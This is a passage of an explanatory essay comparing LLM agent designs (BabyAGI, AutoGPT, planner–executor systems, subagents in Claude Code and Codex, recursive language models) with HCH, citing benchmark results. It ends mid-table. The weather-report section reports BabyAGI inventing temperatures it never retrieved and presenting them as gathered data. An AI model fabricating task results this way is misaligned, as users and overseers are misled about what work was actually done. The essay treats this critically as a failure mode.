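The reordering prompt includes an instruction not to remove any tasks, so the list gets shorter only when the model finishes a task and adds no new ones. If the model adds m tasks per round, the list's length changes by m − 1 per round. When m averages more than 1, the list tends to grow for as long as the program runs.

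LangChain's version has a less obvious weakness in the first row of the table. It stores every result, but when it searches the store it passes on only the names of the matching tasks. The call that executes task 5 can therefore receive the information that task 2 is finished, but not its result.

### A weather report

LangChain ran this version to write that day's weather report for San Francisco, and capped the run at three rounds. The list began with a single task, to make a to-do list. After one round it held five tasks, and writing the report was the third. In the second round the model "gathered" the day's temperature range, 55 to 68 °F. The list then grew to nine tasks, including a comparison with historical averages, and the report dropped to eighth place. One of the new tasks was to determine the probability of rain, although the list already had a task to collect data on expected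 rainfall. In the third round the model checked current conditions and gave the day's range as 60 to 70 °F. The run ended there, after nine model calls, without producing a weather report.

The model invented all the temperatures, since it had no connection to any weather service. LangChain describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "pretend to execute tasks". Fortune reported the same of Nakajima's original, though by mid-April several developers had built versions that actually carried out tasks. The two temperature ranges conflict because the third-round call was told that an earlier call had looked up the range but wasn't given the answer, and made up another one.

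AutoGPT might have done better on the same goal with a working search command. It could have searched for a forecast in the first round, opened a page in the second, written the report to a file in the third and declared the task complete in the fourth. The sketch compares both programs with a person in HCH who wants the same report.

```
AutoGPT    search → open page → write file → finish

BabyAGI    execute → create → reorder → execute → create → reorder → ...

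HCH        root ⇄ "What is the temperature range?"
                ⇄ "Will it rain?"
                ⇄ "Are there any weather warnings?"
```

The first two are chains, even though both programs write down subtasks. BabyAGI's task "Gather data on the expected temperature range for the day" looks like a subquestion in a tree, but its result doesn't return to a parent call that needs it. Instead, the program stores the result, and another model call uses it to create more tasks. In HCH, the answer goes back to the person who asked, who still knows why they wanted it and can use it to finish their report.

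### How the loops failed

In AutoGPT's documentation, Significant Gravitas warned that the program might not perform well in complex, real-world business settings, and asked anyone who found that it did to get in touch. *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes how one user tested the prompt by pasting it into GPT-4 by hand all night, with the flower story as the goal. The user reported a number of bugs and missing commands, and spent as much of the night repairing the prompt as doing anything else. The model also often replied in the wrong format, and a large part of AutoGPT's code existed just to parse its replies.

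A loop of this kind is prone to repetition, because if a command fails and changes nothing, the next call receives almost the same input as before and is likely to choose the same command. Reflexion, a paper on another agent design from early 2023, treats a series of identical actions with identical results as a form of hallucination, and gives its agent a rule for stopping and starting afresh. On AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based game, its agents failed by repeating themselves more often than by taking too long. This is better evidence than users' anecdotes, although the experiments didn't include AutoGPT itself.

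Agents also drifted from their goals. After adding parts of these projects to its toolkit, LangChain reported in *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations* that an ordinary agent could forget its objective a few steps into a long task. It called this observation anecdotal and gave no figures. AutoGPT partly addressed the problem by putting the instruction to choose the next command at the end of its prompt, after the memories and old messages, because that material could distract the model from its immediate job. BabyAGI repeated the objective in all three of its prompts but still drifted. In the weather run, each new task related to San Francisco's weather, but together the new tasks pushed the report further and further down the list.

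Then there was the cost. Significant Gravitas called AutoGPT "quite expensive to run", and Nakajima warned that running BabyAGI continuously could lead to high usage charges. The weather run shows how a bill could grow. Its list had 1 + 4t tasks after t rounds, at least for the two rounds after which LangChain printed it. If that pace continued for 100 rounds, the model would finish 100 tasks and leave 401 waiting. The reordering calls alone would have read

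5 + 9 + 13 + … + 401 = 20,300 task names,

or about 200 for every task completed.

Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI in September 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI*. *What is BabyAGI?*, an IBM overview by Belcic and Stryker, describes it as an educational sandbox rather than something a business would use, which seems fair because it has only 105 lines of code.

### Planning first

In a planner–executor design, one model call writes a list of steps and other calls carry them out. In many versions, the planner revises the list when a step fails.

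The alternative is an agent that decides one step at a time. LangChain's standard agent in 2023 followed ReAct, an agent loop from late 2022 in which the model writes out a thought before each action. AutoGPT worked similarly, drafting a plan in every round but committing only to the next command. An agent of this kind can respond to any surprise, such as a missing web page, in its next call. The disadvantage is that in each call the model has to keep track of the overall goal while handling the details of one step.

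According to LangChain, BabyAGI planned a whole sequence of tasks, executed the first and then planned again. The LangChain team suspected that an explicit list helps an agent keep track of its progress. BabyAGI made two extra calls per task, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Replanning only after a failure takes fewer calls, and some designs, such as ADaPT, go further and divide a step only when the executor can't do it whole.

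Both approaches need a way to recognise failure. This is easy when a command returns an error or a program fails its tests, but much harder when the executor returns a plausible but wrong result. In the weather run, every step appeared to succeed, so a planner that waited for a failure would never have intervened.

According to E2B, a company that makes software for agents, Nakajima's later BabyCatAGI creates its task list only once, then works through it and combines the results into a report. Each task records which earlier tasks it depends on, and the program uses these records to fetch the relevant results. This fixes the fault behind the two temperature ranges, provided that the planner names the right dependencies. Planning only once also stops the list from growing, but the program then cannot add a task when a result shows that one is needed.

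HuggingGPT, a research system from 2023, used separate models for planning and execution. ChatGPT wrote the plan and chose a specialist model for each task, such as one that handles images or speech. Each task in the plan had a type, an identifying number, its inputs and the numbers of the tasks it depended on. For a spoken description of a photograph, the first task would turn the image into text, and the second, which depends on the first, would turn that text into speech. A scaffold can use these dependencies to identify tasks that are safe to run in parallel. The HuggingGPT paper acknowledges that the many calls made the system slow and that it needed a long context window to describe complicated tasks.

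Another system, LLM+P, left the planning to a conventional program. The language model translated the problem into a formal planning language, the program worked out the steps, and the model translated them back into English. This method only works if someone has already described the possible actions formally. Such descriptions exist for some kinds of robots, but not for most office work.

### What a separate planner costs

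Suppose a task takes 30 steps. The standing instructions are 2,000 tokens long, and each step produces 1,000 tokens of results. An agent that decides one step at a time and rereads its full history would read

30 × 2,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 29) = 495,000 tokens.

In a planner–executor design, each executor call might read the instructions, a 500-token plan and the two earlier results its step depends on, for a total of 4,500 tokens. Thirty such calls read about 135,000 tokens. If the planner also revises the plan five times, reading 10,000 tokens each time, the total is roughly 190,000, well under half of what the single loop reads. Discounts for repeated text would narrow the gap in cost, because most of what the single loop reads is its own history.

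The saving comes entirely from context that the executors don't read. If step 19 depends on a detail in the result of step 4, the later call receives that detail only if the plan provided for the connection or the program passed the detail on. The plan is written before any work has begun, when the least information about the task is available. A single loop with the full history in its window still has the detail, although context rot may cause the model to overlook it.

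Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often each design succeeds and how easy it is to tell whether it has succeeded. If the single loop succeeds half the time, it reads 990,000 tokens per success. The planner–executor design could fail four times out of five and still read slightly fewer, about 950,000. This comparison assumes that a test or a person can easily spot failures and that failed attempts do no harm, which is reasonable for a function with good tests but not for emails to customers.

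The choice of models also changes the figures. A mistake in the plan affects every step that follows from it, which is a reason to use a strong, expensive model as the planner and a cheaper one as the executor. But a weaker executor needs a more detailed plan, and a planner that has to specify everything does much of the work itself.

### Steps and subquestions

A planner–executor design is closer to HCH than a single loop is, because each step gets its own call with a mostly empty context window, and the planner may see the reply. But only the planner divides tasks. In the basic design, an executor given a badly chosen step can't split it differently or ask what it is for.

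LangChain's *BabyAGI with Tools* loosens this pattern slightly. Its executor is itself an agent loop, and one of the executor's tools is another model call that turns an objective into a to-do list. As the parent, the executor waits for that call to return, but it gets back only a list of tasks to do itself, with no answers.

HCH gives every subquestion to a separate mind that is as capable as the one that asked and can ask for help in the same way. If the root wants to know the temperature range in San Francisco, the copy who receives that question can ask others whether they have a forecast, learn that nobody does, and reply that the answer can't be found within the tree. The BabyAGI call that received the same question had only one turn and could not consult anyone, and it answered 55 to 68.

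## Orchestrators and subagents

BabyAGI used a single call for each step, but coding agents now usually start a subagent, which can use tools and make as many calls as its part of the task needs. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in March that coding agents widely support this pattern.

### One delegation, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails some of its tests. Running the tests produces a log of 40,000 tokens, and the agent needs only a few lines of it. A delegation would go like this:

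1. The orchestrator outputs a tool call containing a prompt, which asks for the failing tests and their error messages and nothing else.
2. The scaffold starts a new model instance, gives it a set of tools, and puts the prompt into its otherwise nearly empty window.
3. The subagent works through its own loop. It finds the test command, runs it, reads the log and perhaps reruns a test that looks unreliable.
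4. When the subagent finishes, the scaffold adds its last message to the orchestrator's history as the result of the tool call.
5. The orchestrator reads the report, along with any others that have arrived, then delegates again or answers the programmer.

If the real cause was a warning early in the log and the subagent's report omits it, the orchestrator has only the error messages to work from.

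*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) specifies exactly what the orchestrator hands over by defining any agent as a four-part tuple, Φ = (I, C, T, M), for instruction, context, tools and model. The same four parts describe a person in HCH.

| Part | What it holds | In the test example | In HCH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | The objective and what counts as success | List the failing tests with their errors | The question |
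| Context | Background chosen for this subtask | The test command, the files changed today | Whatever the asker writes into the question |
| Tools | The actions the subagent can take | Run commands and read files, but not edit them | Consult the same machine |
| Model | The model that does the work | A cheaper one | Always another copy of Hugh |

The subagent works only from the instruction and context it receives, without the rest of the orchestrator's history, and can act only through the tools it is given. It typically returns a short summary of the result, any relevant files or references, and any error messages. The orchestrator does not receive the subagent's intermediate steps.

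In HCH the tools and the model are the same for every node, so a person can influence a copy only through the wording of the question. An agent's orchestrator also chooses each subagent's model and tools. If it picks a model that is too weak or leaves out a tool that the subtask needs, a well-written prompt won't help.

Ruan and colleagues argue that most existing systems use only part of this freedom. Some give subagents a clean context window but no special abilities. Others offer a fixed set of roles that programmers wrote in advance, which can't cover every subtask. In AOrchestra, the orchestrator fills in all four parts each time it delegates. It can only delegate or finish with an answer, so it never opens a file or runs a command itself.

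With Gemini 3 Flash as the model, AOrchestra solved 80.0% of tasks at the first attempt on GAIA (general questions that need several steps and tools), 52.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work in a command line) and 82.0% on SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software projects). The best of the other systems, with the same model, solved 66.1%, 34.3% and 64.0%.

That lead shrinks when each system gets three attempts and needs only one success. It falls from 18 points to 1 on SWE-bench Verified, and from about 19 to 6 on Terminal-Bench. Rerunning an ordinary agent could therefore have achieved much of the gain on those two tests, if someone could tell which attempt was right. With DeepSeek V3.2, a simple coding agent beat AOrchestra on SWE-bench Verified at the first attempt, by 84% to 76%. Some of the rival systems may also have run under poor conditions. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code solved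 25% of those tasks, while a plain ReAct loop solved 63%.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the feature that lets Claude, the company's chatbot, research a question on the web and in a user's documents. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context window, because the scaffold cuts off the history once it passes 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, usually three to five at a time, and each searches a different aspect of the question. When they have all reported, the lead agent decides whether it needs another round. Finally, a separate agent goes through the sources and attaches citations to the claims.

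All the figures in the account are Anthropic's own. On its internal research test, a system with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. The test isn't public, and Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores. If the gain is relative and the maximum score is 100%, the single agent must have scored below about 53%. In one example, the task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided the companies among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

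The extra tokens may explain much of the improvement. According to Anthropic, agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and systems with several agents about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic thinks these systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. It would be fairer to compare them with a single agent allowed four times as many tokens, but that agent would eventually fill its context window, whereas five subagents each have their own.

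Better models can also narrow the gap. Anthropic found a larger performance gain from moving to Claude Sonnet 4 than from doubling the token budget of Claude Sonnet 3.7. The 90.2% figure is for models from spring 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much a current model would gain.

The lead agent's prompts caused many of the early failures. Given a prompt as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both covered supply chains in 2025. Anthropic's remedy was to have the lead agent state an objective, an output format, the tools and sources to use, and the limits of each task. Early versions also started 50 subagents for simple questions, so the developers wrote rules of scale into the lead agent's prompt:

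- For a simple fact, use one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls.
- For a direct comparison, use two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each.
- For complex research, use more than ten subagents with clearly separate responsibilities.

The lead agent waits for every subagent in a group to finish before it continues. It can't redirect a subagent that has misunderstood its task, the subagents can't warn one another about duplicate work, and one slow search delays everything. Even so, running searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions.

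Anthropic advised against the design when all the agents need the same context or when the parts depend heavily on one another. It gave most coding tasks as an example, because they have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. Some developers go further and argue against splitting the context at all.

### Subagents in Claude Code and Codex

Even so, coding agents adopted subagents. OpenAI's documentation for Codex, its coding agent, gives context rot as one reason to use them.

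Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the Claude Code documentation, lists what a subagent's context window contains at the start: its own standing instructions, Claude's description of the task, the project's instruction files, and a snapshot of the state of the code. The window does not include the conversation so far or the files Claude has already read. If the user said earlier that a folder was off limits, the subagent learns this only if Claude repeats it or the instruction files include it. The built-in, read-only Explore subagent also skips the instruction files to save time and money.

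Claude Code has two exceptions to the usual cycle, in which a subagent starts with a fresh context window and returns a short report. One is the fork, a subagent that inherits the entire conversation. Nobody has to summarise the background for a fork, but it also inherits the clutter. Only its final result goes back to the main conversation. When a task needs the same background, a fork costs less than a fresh subagent because the provider can reuse its processing of the shared text.

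Claude can also message a finished subagent, which then resumes with its full history. This resembles strong HCH, but a resumed subagent continues from where it stopped, so Claude can't send two different follow-ups to the same earlier state, which Ought's versioned copies make possible.

By default, a custom subagent runs on the same model as the conversation that started it, though users can assign cheaper models to particular subagents. AutoGPT's helpers, by contrast, used an older model than the main loop.

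Until June 2026, a Claude Code subagent couldn't start another. According to Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, a third-party guide, version 2.1.172 removed that restriction on 9 June and allowed five levels. A reviewer subagent, for example, can now start one verifier for each problem it finds. Anthropic's documentation now gives a default limit of three layers below the main conversation. Users can change the limit, and setting it to 1 turns nesting off.

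Codex is less clear-cut because a project can choose its maximum depth. OpenAI's *Subagents* lists this setting, which counts the root session as 0, and another for the number of agents open at once. Its example for reviewing code changes sets the maximum depth to 1 and the limit to six agents. One agent explores the code, one looks for errors and security risks, and one checks the documentation, and none of them can delegate. OpenClaw, another agent program, also caps depth. Agents above the bottom level can start others, up to five active children each by default, and agents at the bottom can't.

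The two coding agents also differ in who starts delegation. Claude Code lets Claude delegate whenever a task matches a subagent's description. *The Official Codex Subagents Documentation* (Vaughan, 2026) reported in May that Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. A month later, *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) described a "proactive" setting and a token budget that all the subagents share. The sample configuration sets the budget at 100,000 tokens, and Codex aborts the turn when they run out. Because the budget is shared, an early subagent can use up the tokens that a later one needs, unlike in Ought's tree, where the allotments are separate.

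### Dividing work and joining it again

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models act as orchestrators. It has 400 problems, 50 for each of eight types of task. The orchestrator can't use tools, answer by itself or see all of the material, so its score depends on what it delegates to subagents and how it uses their reports. Every orchestrator chooses its subagents from the same set of smaller models.

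Among the orchestrators, GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, came last with 25.2. The small models averaged between 17.9 and 24.4 when they worked alone. The gap between these scores and the orchestrators' doesn't isolate the effect of delegation, because the strongest orchestrators never ran alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran both alone and as an orchestrator, so its scores are the closest to a direct comparison, although as an orchestrator it could also call on other models.

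| Task | Alone | As orchestrator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer questions across long documents | 16.1 | 40.4 |
| Write a long survey from several papers | 26.2 | 40.5 |
| Review a paper from several perspectives | 65.4 | 78.2 |
| Solve hard mathematics problems | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| Fill in a large table from web searches | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| Explore an unknown map for keys and chests | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Find the cause of a software failure | 3.2 | 2.0 |
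| Download the right versions of many files | 40.1 | 34.3 |

The largest gain was on the long documents, which total more than 200,000 tokens per problem. Downloading files is harder to parallelize than it looks, because the benchmark includes decoy drafts, duplicates and outdated versions with similar names, and the orchestrator has to keep the final set consistent. Almost every system did poorly at searching for the cause of a failure, and even GPT-5.4 scored only 10.0.

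Gao and colleagues also had a model grade how well each orchestrator divided the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. Combining scored consistently lower than the other two, and weaker models did especially badly at it. The drop was largest on the survey and the web table, where the orchestrator has to turn many partial outputs into one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a model's grades can be biased, though they also compared the grades with human ones.

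Running more subagents at once didn't reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5, whose developers trained it to manage swarms of subagents, ran the most in parallel on average, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with fewer. Starting ten subagents saves little time if nine of them then wait for the tenth.

Gao and colleagues then gave the orchestrators written lessons from earlier runs, including notes on what each subagent model was good at. GPT-5.4's score rose from 10.0 to 16.4 on software failures and from 48.2 to 54.7 on surveys. The notes about the subagent models made the most difference of the three kinds of lesson. An orchestrator in HCH wouldn't need such notes, because it and its subagents are all copies of Hugh, who already knows what he can do.

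### When delegation beats a single agent

*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison that SwarmBench lacks, testing eight models with and without subagents on 166 office-style tasks, such as managing an online course or analysing shop data. Because people can disagree about when a task deserves delegation, the researchers labelled every task in advance, judging that 89 needed subagents and 77 didn't.

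MS-Eval converts the results into indices, where 50% means the two designs did equally well. The table turns these back into ratios for six of the models. The success column compares the two designs on the tasks where the model chose to delegate, and the cost column covers only those it solved.

| Model | Tasks delegated, of 166 | Delegated when unnecessary | Success rate against working alone | Cost against working alone |
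| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 17% | 29% higher | 0.96 times |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 121 | 60% | 19% higher | 1.6 times |
| GLM-5.3 | 131 | 65% | 3% higher | 1.5 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77 | 30% | 15% lower | 1.9 times |
| MiniMax M3 | 25 | 9% | 25% lower | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 154 | 94% | 26% lower | 2.7 times |

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost everything, and subagents lowered its success rate and raised its cost by $4.20 per task across all 166 tasks. Kimi K3 delegated only about a third of the tasks and was the only model to improve on success, steps and cost together. Its success rate on the full set rose by 10.2 points and its cost fell by $0.40 per task. Delegating sparingly isn't enough by itself, as MiniMax M3's results show. All eight models ran in Kimi Code, a scaffold from Kimi's developer, which may have suited some of them better than others.

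In the most informative test, Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the annotators' delegation plans, which it followed closely. It succeeded about as often as when it worked alone and needed about 13% fewer steps on the benchmark's measure of efficiency, but it cost 3.2 times as much. The annotators had tried to maximise parallel work and keep exploration out of the main context window, and a plan written to minimise cost might have looked different.

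Ding and colleagues also compared all 1,328 pairs of runs. The version with subagents available did better in 625 pairs and worse in 703. Its main agent delegated nothing in 305 of the better runs and 254 of the worse ones, so those differences came from something else, perhaps a different prompt or luck. In the remaining pairs, delegation was followed by a better result 320 times and a worse one 449 times. The most common benefits of delegation were keeping bulky material out of the main agent's context window and running parts of the task in parallel. The main harms were delegating work that didn't need it and passing on a subagent's mistake. The latter happened in over half the cases where a success became a failure.

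These results partly conflict with Ruan and colleagues' case for creating new subagents for each task. In MS-Eval, DeepSeek did better with fixed specialists, such as a financial analyst and a report writer, than with general-purpose subagents. It failed to delegate on 53% of the tasks that needed delegation when it had general-purpose subagents, compared with 17% when it had specialists. A fixed list of specialists may help by reminding the model what it could hand over. MS-Eval didn't include a system that writes its own specialists, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

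The evidence favours delegation when the parts are independent and the material is too long or too messy for one context window. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests delegating when a task involves exploring ten or more files or has three or more independent pieces of work. Anthropic's documentation recommends staying in the main conversation for quick changes and for work whose stages share a lot of context. In the contract search, subagents are clearly suited to checking expiry dates but not to finding conflicting clauses.

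### A long-lived root

These systems usually build a tree of depth one, with the orchestrator at the root. The orchestrator has the user's original request, while the subagents have only the orchestrator's rewritten versions of it. The orchestrator also runs for the whole task, whereas each subagent starts with a clean context window and ends after one job. If an orchestrator sends out five rounds of ten subagents and each returns 2,000 tokens, the reports add 100,000 tokens to its history. In Claude Code, subagents also lack the tool for asking the user a question, so an uncertain subagent has to guess or mention its uncertainty in its report.

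In HCH, every person below the root is as capable as the root. The root can read ten answers and stop, because each copy has already combined the results from its own part of the tree. An orchestrator with a single layer of subagents has to combine all the results itself, which is the part of the job that the models tested in SwarmBench did worst.

In AOrchestra's terms, a subagent becomes an orchestrator when its tool set includes delegation. Claude Code controls depth by removing the delegation tool from subagents at the limit. With ten children per node, its default three layers would give about a millionth as many instances as cousin_it's ten-level HCH. Claude Code sets no limit on the total number of subagents, but by default it does not start another while 20 are running.

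## Models that call themselves recursively

Delegation is recursive when a child can delegate in the same way as its parent. In a planner–executor design, the planner has to guess which steps are small enough for the executor before the executor tries them. A recursive child can decide whether to divide its part after examining it or failing at it.

### Splitting on demand

Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, divide a task only after a failure. One of their examples is an agent that has to put a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar house:

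1. An executor, which is an ordinary agent loop, tries the whole task and ends by reporting that it has completed the task or that it has failed.
2. If it reports failure, a planner call writes three to five steps and states how they combine. Steps joined by AND must all succeed in order. Steps joined by OR are alternatives, such as looking for the mug on the countertop or in the cabinet.
3. The program applies the same procedure to each step, up to a maximum depth.

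With GPT-3.5 in both roles, ADaPT solved 71.6% of the AlfWorld household tasks, against 43.3% for the executor alone. Three attempts at the whole task raised the executor's score only to 47.8%, so extra attempts don't explain most of the gain. On TextCraft, a text game about crafting Minecraft items, the success rate rose from 26.9% to 78.2% for items with two-level recipes and from 1.8% to 38.7% for three-level recipes. ADaPT also divided the harder recipes more deeply.

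ADaPT depends on the executor recognising its own failures. In these games the environment responds to every action, and the executor's reports closely matched the true results. When a failure looks like a success, as in BabyAGI's weather run, ADaPT would not split the task. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that models can misjudge their own work, and they suggest external checks for tasks such as question answering.

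In ADaPT, an ordinary program decides when to recurse. Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *THREAD*, leave the decision to the model. When the model writes a special marker, the scaffold pauses it and starts a child on the same model with the same instructions. The child can start children of its own. If c is the context a thread starts from and Y is the text it has written so far, each call to a child updates the parent's text like this:

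Y ← Y + ψ(THREAD(φ(Y)))

The function φ selects what the child reads, which in the tests was the last line the parent had written. ψ selects what the parent gets back, which was whatever the child printed at the end. An agent told to clean a bowl might start a child to find it, and that child might start others to check particular places. The parent gets back only the bowl's location, then decides what to do next. ADaPT's planner, by contrast, writes its short plan before any step runs.

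With GPT-3.5, THREAD solved 95.5% of the AlfWorld tasks and ADaPT solved 82.1%. With CodeLlama-7b, a much smaller model, THREAD solved 91.0% and ADaPT solved 35.1%. The prompts contained worked examples for each type of household task, though. When Schroeder and colleagues used one general prompt for every type, THREAD's success rate with CodeLlama-7b fell to 61.9%, while its rate with GPT-3.5 stayed at 95.5%.

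Both systems still need the user's prompt to fit in the root's context window, so neither would help with 200 contracts that together exceed it.

### A prompt stored as a variable

The recursive language model, or RLM, that Zhang and colleagues designed keeps the prompt out of the window. From outside it works like a plain model, taking a prompt and returning a response. Inside, a scaffold stores the prompt in a Python session that keeps its variables from one block of code to the next. Programmers call such a session a REPL, for "read-eval-print loop". Algorithm 1 in their paper runs as follows:

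1. The scaffold opens the session, stores the prompt P as a variable, and adds a function that calls a model.
2. It starts the root's history with short metadata, such as the length of P, its first few characters and how to access the rest.
3. The root reads the history and writes a block of code.
4. The session runs the code, which can search P, cut it into slices, call a model on each slice and store the replies in new variables.
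5. The scaffold adds the code to the history, along with the beginning and length of whatever the code printed.
6. If the code has set a variable called Final, the scaffold returns its value as the response. Otherwise the loop goes back to step 3.

Step 5 keeps the history short. If 200 sub-calls return 2,000 tokens each, all 400,000 tokens stay in the session, and the root reads only what it prints, up to a limit. *Recursive Language Models* gives the general rule that if each turn adds at most c tokens to a window of K tokens, the root has about K/c turns, each of which can start any number of sub-calls. A later set-up in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) limits printed output to 20,000 characters per block, or roughly 5,000 tokens. At that rate, GPT-5's input limit of 272,000 tokens would allow about 50 turns.

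The llm_query function makes a plain model call. When the maximum depth is above 1, the session also has rlm_query, which starts a complete RLM with its own session. The instructions recommend rlm_query for sub-tasks that need several steps of reasoning or their own plan for splitting the text.

### Three flaws in a similar design

Zhang and colleagues compare this with Algorithm 2, a more conventional agent loop that can also run code, search and make sub-calls. They identify three flaws in it:

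- It puts the user's prompt into the model's window, so the prompt can't be longer than the window, and the scaffold has to compact the history when it fills up.
- The model writes the final answer out itself, so the answer can't be longer than the model's output limit.
- Sub-calls are a separate action that code can't trigger, so the model has to write out every delegated task individually.

The contract search shows why the third flaw matters. Comparing every pair of 20 groups of contracts took 190 calls, each reading 100,000 tokens. An RLM could start them all with a few lines:

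```
for i in range(20):
    for j in range(i + 1, 20):
        question = "List any clauses that conflict: " + group[i] + group[j]
        reports.append(llm_query(question))
```

To write out each call in full, a model would have to copy 19 million tokens of contracts, about 150 times GPT-6 Astra's output limit. Coding agents can avoid the copying by giving subagents file names instead of text, but they still have to write 190 delegations.

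Keeping the prompt out of the window made a large difference in the tests. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of CodeAct, a code-writing agent, that could make sub-calls from its code but had the whole prompt in its window. With GPT-5, it scored 28.4 on OOLONG-Pairs, compared with 58.0 for an RLM of depth 1. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions about 1,000 documents, it scored 0 because the 6 to 11 million tokens of input didn't fit, while the RLM scored 91.3.

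### Two runs

One BrowseComp-Plus question asked who won a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. The documents totaled 8.3 million tokens. GPT-5's first block of code searched them for phrases such as "beauty pageant" and for names of Filipino dishes and places it had guessed from the question. GPT-5 then sent one promising document to a sub-call, which returned a name. Two more sub-calls confirmed the answer, which was correct. The run cost about eight cents because most of the text was never given to a model.

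Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, had more difficulty with an OOLONG-Pairs question. The input was a list of nearly 800 short trivia questions, each with the ID of the user who asked it. The task was to list every pair of users who had each asked at least one question about an abbreviation or an abstract concept. Qwen3-Coder's code sent the questions in batches of 100 to sub-calls, which labelled them by type. Ordinary code then found 131 matching users and combined them into 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs.

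At that point the answer was stored in a variable, but the scaffold didn't accept Qwen3-Coder's attempt to return it. The model checked the pairs, labelled the questions again with new sub-calls, and repeated this several times. When the scaffold finally prompted it for an answer, the root model wrote an incorrect one instead of using the variable. The run cost $1.12.

The successful half of that run also shows what OOLONG-Pairs measures. The number of pairs grows with the square of the input, but the sub-calls only have to label each question once, because a label doesn't depend on any other line. A program then does all the pairing with almost no compute. Finding conflicts between contracts requires judging each pair of clauses, so a high score on OOLONG-Pairs is weak evidence of ability on that kind of task.

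### Results by depth

In the GPT-5 runs, GPT-5-mini made all the sub-calls. Zhang and colleagues don't name a second model for the Qwen3-Coder runs, so Qwen3-Coder presumably made its own sub-calls. The table gives scores out of 100. "Alone" means the model read the whole prompt in one call, and depth 0 means it had the code session but couldn't make sub-calls. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about large codebases.

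| Root model | Task | Alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 | BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5 | OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 | OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | CodeQA | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
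| Qwen3-Coder | BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, most of the gain comes from the code session alone, at depth 0. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent using GPT-5, scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus when the documents were in a file, slightly better than any of the RLMs.

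Sub-calls matter more when the answer depends on nearly every line. On OOLONG, GPT-5 scored lower with a code session and no sub-calls than it did alone, because keyword search is a poor way to judge what a question is about. Adding sub-calls to do the judging raised its score from 36.0 to 56.0. The two further levels of recursion added only 2 points, equivalent to one question out of 50.

OOLONG-Pairs is the only task on which GPT-5 kept improving substantially with depth. Questions there cost an average of $0.39 at depth 3, against $0.33 at depth 1 and $0.69 with no sub-calls. The improvement can't be due to length, because 32,000 tokens fit easily in one call. Perhaps a sub-call with its own code session labels the lines more carefully, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. The size of the gain is uncertain because the sample was small.

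Qwen3-Coder's scores on CodeQA fell from 66.0 at depth 0 to 44.0 at depth 3. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model often writes code with syntax errors, and at greater depths the sub-calls write faulty code too. The sub-calls' faulty code can explain only part of the fall, because 10 of the 22 points were lost between depth 0 and depth 1, where the sub-calls are plain model calls that don't run code. On BrowseComp-Plus, the model gained 23 points between depth 1 and depth 2. Its average over the four tasks barely changed, from 43.2 at depth 0 to 41.5 at depth 3.

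Qwen3-Coder also made far more sub-calls than GPT-5, averaging about 500 in its successful runs on OOLONG, while GPT-5 made about ten for similar questions. On one question, Qwen3-Coder wrote a function that made a separate call for every line. The researchers had already instructed it to combine its questions, because without that instruction it made thousands of calls for basic tasks.

### When the root tries to do everything itself

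Zhang and colleagues also tested reasoning problems with short prompts, using LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems built from smaller ones that depend on each other. The team used GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, with a maximum depth of 1, and in some runs added hints on how to divide the problem.

| Method | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
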